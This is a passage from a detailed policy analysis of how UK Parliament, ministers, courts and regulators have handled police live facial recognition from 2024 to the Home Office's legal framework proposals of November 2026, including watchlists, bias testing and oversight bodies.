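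The committee wanted Parliament to regulate LFR, but none of its recommendations asked the police to stop using it in the meantime. This position was clearly weaker than the one the Commons committee took in 2019, when the Met had only run trials.

In the legal section of its letter, the committee rightly doubted that *Bridges* gave every force a secure basis for LFR, and quoted the Court of Appeal's finding that officers had too much discretion. But in another passage, quoted by Edgar in *Facial Recognition Regulation Needed, House of Lords Says*, it said the case had "turned on a narrow point on equalities". The police had lost on three grounds, of which equalities was only one, so the committee weakened its own case by describing the judgment so narrowly.

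### The government's response

Ministers replied on 25 March 2024, within the committee's deadline. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee’s letter* takes the requests in turn:

| The committee's request | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| A basis for LFR in primary legislation, and a legislative framework for its deployment | A "comprehensive legal framework" already exists, including common law powers |
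| An explanation of how forces lend LFR to one another | The borrowing force must have its own policies and carries the legal liability |
| Compulsory national training and standards | College guidance covers training; police bodies will consider what more is needed as use grows beyond four forces |
| A definition of "serious crime" | No definition; police may also use LFR against less serious offences |
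| Statutory criteria for watchlists, and possibly independent approval | The guidance lists the categories, and the police are best placed to choose |
| National rules, or at least guidelines, for assessing crowd scanning before and after deployment | Existing law has enough safeguards |
| An enforceable national procedure for informing the public | Signs, leaflets, social media and published policies are a good model |
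| Regular assessment of public attitudes | Polls show strong support |
| Published feedback from LFR operators | Unnecessary, because officers already make the decisions |
| Published information on what happens after officers approach someone | A government factsheet and police documents provide it |
| More explainable systems and independent scrutiny of the technology | The National Physical Laboratory has tested the software |
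| Compulsory entries in the algorithm register | The Home Office will work out with other departments how best to apply this to policing |
| A national ethics committee | An existing advisory group plans to pilot this role from April 2024 |
| Local scrutiny panels, like those for stop and search | Existing regulators and the courts provide substantial oversight |
| An explanation of why the UK differs from other democracies | Each country decides for itself, and the UK is "leading the way" |

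The government made small concessions on the register and the ethics committee, and otherwise defended existing arrangements. Some of its answers did not address the question. In its answer on other democracies, it cited an estimate that nearly 70% of the world's police forces have some form of facial recognition, which does not show how those countries regulate live use. Its answer on public attitudes left out Chiswick's evidence that support falls in some communities.

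### Testing the "comprehensive legal framework"

The government had good grounds for saying that the police have the power to use LFR. The High Court had said so in 2019, and its judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo)* (2026) records that even the campaigners who later challenged the Met accepted it. Ministers were also right that, after *Bridges*, the rules limiting this power need not all be in an Act.

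They went too far in writing that the use of LFR had been "tested by the courts and found lawful". The police had lost the only case to reach the Court of Appeal, as they acknowledged a few pages earlier in the same response. The College had since written guidance to correct the faults, but no court had yet ruled on whether the Met's policy met the required standard.

The word "comprehensive" was harder to justify because the College's guidance, which the response included as an annex, expressly excludes from its scope the use of linked cameras to track a person from place to place. It also excludes LFR run on video feeds from private companies. General privacy and data laws would still apply to both, but the detailed rules that ministers relied on to fill the gaps in those laws would not. Ministers did not respond directly to the committee's warning about linked cameras.

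Ministers argued, reasonably, against detailed legislation because technology changes faster than Parliament can amend an Act. They preferred broad principles in primary legislation, with more specific rules beneath them. The committee had proposed much the same structure in 2022, but it wanted ministers to write the specific rules and answer to Parliament for them. Under the existing arrangements, the College of Policing and the police wrote those rules, so the Met could change who went on its watchlists without asking Parliament.

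In the same response, the government also promised a three-year roadmap that would help forces use LFR more, let officers identify people in the street with a handheld version, and let police search all the image databases available to them at once.

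## From the MPs' debate of November 2024 to the promised law

When Labour won the general election of July 2024, police were already using LFR vans and the argument over the law was unresolved. Labour ministers set out their position on 13 November, in a Westminster Hall debate secured by the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale.

### The debate of 13 November 2024

Whittingdale represents Maldon in Essex, where the police had bought two vans that August. In his opening speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024), he described spending half an hour with officers on Chelmsford High Street. Their cameras compared about 1,500 faces with a watchlist of 639 people, from suspected shoplifters to people under sexual harm prevention orders. About ten alerts led to conversations with officers, and two of those led to arrests. The chief constable had told him that 25 deployments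 across Essex had produced 26 arrests and one false alert.

He was impressed and rejected Liberty's call for a ban, but he objected that no Act set out how the police should use the technology. He thought forces were generally behaving responsibly and setting the threshold as recommended, but nothing obliged them to.

Dawn Butler, the Labour MP who had questioned the Met in 2023, feared that a force might lower its threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to get more matches and show that its system was worth the money. She gave no example of a force doing so, but the National Physical Laboratory's test supports her concern about the consequences, since the software's racial bias became significant at lower settings. She also argued that LFR makes people prove their innocence. Chris Philp, by then the Conservative shadow home secretary, replied that an alert only gives officers a reason to check someone's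 identity and is not evidence for a conviction. He was right about convictions, but Butler's description fits what happened to Shaun Thompson when he was stopped on the street.

Another Labour MP, Bell Ribeiro-Addy, said LFR would add to the disproportionate number of stops that people of colour already face. She cited a Big Brother Watch finding that more than 89% of all British police LFR alerts had been wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition*. Her argument about trust did not depend on this figure, which went back to the earliest trials and was therefore a poor guide to how the Met's system performed in 2024.

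Several MPs were more concerned about how LFR would be used and overseen than about its accuracy. Siân Berry, a Green MP, had watched the Met's first deployments as a member of the London Assembly. She said the force had never been open about its watchlists, despite her requests, and that early promises to tell the public about every deployment had "faded away". David Davis, a Conservative, recalled that the police had introduced number plate recognition to track IRA terrorists travelling from Liverpool to London, then used it for a dozen other purposes without Parliament's approval. He wanted judges to oversee LFR. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed thought LFR would discourage people from joining protests. James McMurdock of Reform UK accepted that a human check on each match could work well, but did not want the software attached to every CCTV camera without people knowing. Only Bobby Dean,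 speaking for the Liberal Democrats, suggested halting the use of LFR until MPs had resolved their doubts.

Philp made the fullest case for the technology. He said that police had deployed it roughly weekly for nine months in Croydon, the south London borough he represents, and had arrested about 200 people they would not otherwise have caught, including a man wanted for two rapes dating back to 2017. He also told MPs that LFR was 4,500 times less likely than stop and search to lead to an inappropriate stop, as Parallel Parliament records.

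Philp was wrong to compare the roughly 70% of searches that find nothing with a false alert rate of one in 6,000, because that rate counts everyone who walks past the camera. It is fairer to compare searches with alerts. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, counts 2,077 Met alerts in 2024–25. Arrests followed about 46% of them (962), while Philp put the share of successful searches at 25% to 30%. LFR still does better on this measure, but by much less than he claimed.

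Philp had been policing minister in March 2024, when the government told the Lords committee that the legal framework was comprehensive. He now saw "some merit" in clarifying the rules nationally. He preferred regulations, which ministers could update, over a detailed Act, and opposed restrictions as tight as the European Union's.

Dame Diana Johnson, the policing minister, replied for the government and listed the laws that already applied, but agreed that "no one specific law gives the police the power to use live facial recognition", according to Parallel Parliament. She said the Met had made more than 460 arrests through LFR since January and arrested more than 45 registered sex offenders for breaching their conditions. Some senior officers had told her that the lack of a specific framework was holding them back, partly because they expected legal challenges. This gave ministers who wanted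 more LFR a reason to legislate. Johnson promised only to meet regulators and civil society groups before the end of the year, and confirmed that money for new vans was still being spent.

Whittingdale asked in writing on 26 November whether she would legislate. The answer again cited existing law and the need for time to think (reproduced in Streetguide, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2024). Johnson also wrote to the Commons Home Affairs Committee about police facial recognition on 17 December (Home Affairs Committee, *Letter from the Minister of State for Policing, Fire and Crime Prevention*, 2025).

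MPs had discussed police use of LFR before the November 2024 debate. They discussed the Met's trials in Westminster Hall in May 2019, and argued about police facial recognition on 16 January 2024 in the committee examining the Criminal Justice Bill, as Philp's letter correcting his Croydon figures shows. Peers had also debated the subject in 2022. Computer Weekly was therefore mistaken in calling the November debate the first time MPs had openly discussed police use of LFR. Privacy International's *PI write to UK MPs following a debate in parliament* made a similar mistake, as did Butler in the debate itself. The debate may have been the first in the Commons with a motion solely about police use of LFR.

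### Ministers accept the need for a new law

The government changed its position about a year later. In a written answer in late 2025, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the Home Office described the existing legal framework as "complicated, inflexible and difficult for the public and police to understand". It opened its consultation on a replacement on 4 December.

Ministers did not concede that the police had been acting unlawfully. Five days later Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, told the Lords that there was "an established legal basis" but that the government planned to introduce a bespoke framework (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the written statement that launched the consultation, the Home Office said it wanted to support the adoption of facial recognition with a clearer legal framework. The committees had asked for legislation mainly to restrain the police, while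 ministers wanted it partly to give forces the confidence to use the technology more.

### The human rights committee's letters

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wrote to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, on 18 December 2025 with concerns that included children. Liberty's journalists and The Times had found 1,600 cases of police putting images of children aged 12 to 18 on LFR watchlists, according to Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report*. The cases came from forces across the country, not only the Met. Liberty's *Children on facial recognition watchlists shows need for safeguards* (2025) called for a halt to the roll-out until laws were in place.

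In reply to a separate parliamentary question on 23 December, Hanson said that the police use facial recognition to find missing children as well as suspects, and that the College of Policing's guidance sets out who may go on a watchlist (Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025)). It is therefore unclear from the total of 1,600 how many of the children were suspects. A missing child and a child wanted for robbery need different protections, and Parliament had not decided on the protections for either.

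The committee's other concern was racial bias. The Home Office had just published a National Physical Laboratory report on the algorithm that forces use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The Met's LFR runs on different software, NEC's NeoFace, which the laboratory had tested separately in 2022. The later findings therefore apply to the Met's searches of the national database, but not to its LFR.

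The findings were still serious. In a letter of 19 March 2026, Lord Alton of Liverpool, the committee's chair, passed on Liberty's reminder that at certain settings the software was 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian faces than for white ones. Emily Keaney, the deputy information commissioner, said her office had learned of the bias only the week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

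Sarah Jones, who had succeeded Johnson as policing minister, answered the committee's first letter on 9 February. She said that the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which forces would pilot, and stressed that people rather than algorithms make the decisions. Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026) records that her department also pointed out that the old software found the right person in 99% of searches when that person was in the database. A high rate helps police catch suspects but does not protect innocent people whom the software puts forward by mistake.

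In his March letter, Alton asked whether forces outside the pilot were still using the biased software. Jones had said that the new software could be used at settings with no statistically significant bias, so he also asked whether the police had to use those settings. He asked how many people the police had wrongly arrested after a mistaken match, citing the recent arrest of an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away. Since Jones had called the law complicated and inflexible, he also asked whether wider use of facial recognition should wait for the new framework. The government had just announced 40 more LFR vans, which would bring the national total to 50, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

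Jones wrote to the committee again on 11 May, four weeks after its deadline (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Policing Crime* (2026)). By then she had told MPs that Mahmood had commissioned the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches, including whether they had caused wrongful arrests (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)). The roll-out of vans went ahead in the meantime, but forces had to wait for the new algorithm, which the Home Office said in November 2026 they could start rolling out the following year. The department also described the software as "without bias", dropping the qualification about settings that Alton had asked Jones to explain.

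### The High Court ruling and the Croydon cameras

The government's legal position strengthened in 2026, when Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their High Court challenge to the Met's LFR policy. They had argued that the policy left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, the fault that had made South Wales Police's rules unlawful in the *Bridges* case.

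The judges found the Met's rules on hotspots and watchlists specific enough, which settled the question that *Bridges* had left open for London. They did not decide whether the policy was wise, or whether Parliament rather than the Met should write it.

Meanwhile the Met had extended LFR from vans to fixed cameras, which it piloted in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. By July the Met was pursuing a roll-out of new static cameras, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

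The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they deter offenders, because it comes from one area over six months, with no comparison to similar places without cameras. Philp had also told MPs that LFR vans were visiting Croydon about once a week in 2024, so facial recognition was already in use there the previous year. A few weeks after the pilot ended, Jones acknowledged that the Home Office had not formally assessed the effect of facial recognition cameras on local crime, or compared them with traditional policing (Parallel Parliament).

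The police also continued to decide whether to use the cameras at protests. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether forces should use facial recognition at demonstrations, Jones announced no special rule. She cited forces' duty to monitor a protest if they expect serious disorder, and said every deployment must be necessary and proportionate (Parallel Parliament).

### Lord Foster questions the home secretary

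Mahmood appeared before the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, now chaired by Lord Foster of Bath, on 7 July 2026. The committee's *Work of the Home Office* (2026) gives the exchange in an uncorrected transcript, which neither the peers nor Mahmood had had the chance to amend.

Lord Anderson of Ipswich asked whether the new law would cover shops and other businesses as well as the police. Mahmood had not decided. She said the Police Reform Bill would turn the existing rules, developed through court cases, into a single code, and that there would be one expert oversight body.

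Foster then asked why the government was taking so long and why, if the technology needed a proper legal underpinning, Mahmood had allowed it to spread from mobile units to fixed cameras without one. Mahmood replied that the courts had found LFR, "as it has been used by police forces", to be legal. When Foster reminded her that she had called for new law, she said that it was needed for clarity and consistency across 43 forces, about 18 of which had used LFR. She added that the judgments did not cover future changes in the technology.

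Her answer slightly overstated what the courts had approved, because the 2026 ruling covered one force's policy and each force writes its own. She also did not say whether she counted fixed cameras as part of the current use that the courts had approved or as a change they had not considered. Her argument that a practice can be lawful and still need better rules was stronger, and it was close to what the Lords committee had been saying since 2022.

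She thought moving from a consultation to a bill within the year was "a pretty good record". Foster replied that people might question that. The Home Office had planned to publish its response within 12 weeks, but took almost nine months from the close of the consultation on 12 February.

### The proposals of November 2026

The government published its plans on 4 November. It had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), but did not treat them as representative of public opinion. It also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

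The new law would give the police, for the first time, specific statutory powers to use facial recognition and similar technologies, and obligations about how they use them. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it would also cover other public bodies, which could use the tools for law enforcement and some safeguarding work. Parliament could add further technologies later.

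The main restriction is that police use must be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. How much this would restrain the Met depends on the drafting, because officers in central London could believe that on almost any day. The Met's own policy is already stricter in some respects, since it requires a hotspot to meet a statistical test. Ministers also promised independent testing of the technology for bias by age, gender and race, and a statutory code of practice binding on every force. They did not announce a requirement for a judge to approve each deployment in advance, the safeguard that Butler had pointed to in EU law.

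An independent body would replace several existing watchdogs, advise on standards and check that forces comply. If a force seriously broke the rules, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop it using the technology. It would be the first regulator dedicated to these tools with a way to halt their use. Businesses that use facial recognition against crime would get a separate code, which answered Anderson's question in principle.

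William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose role the new body is likely to absorb, supported the plan. He had seen forces operating LFR differently and thought national standards could help. But in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he said the proposals lacked detail in important areas. The government had not explained how to measure necessity and proportionality, or who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. It had not settled which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. He also asked how the code for businesses would be enforced, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

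His question about the Act and the code matters most for Parliament's control over the Met. MPs and peers can amend a bill, but they usually have much less influence over a code that ministers write afterwards. If the limits on watchlists and locations appear only in the code, Parliament will have authorised LFR without deciding whom the police may look for or where.

Mahmood had told the Lords committee in July to expect the Police Reform Bill later in the year. When Webster commented in mid-November, the government had still not introduced it.

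On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened a wider inquiry into technology in policing. Its chair, Dame Karen Bradley, wants to examine whether buying technology nationally will bring benefits faster and more cheaply, and what safeguards police data needs. LFR is one of the subjects, alongside software that triages non-emergency calls and transcribes notes. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) also invites evidence on the governance needed to keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. Submissions are due by 3 February 2027.
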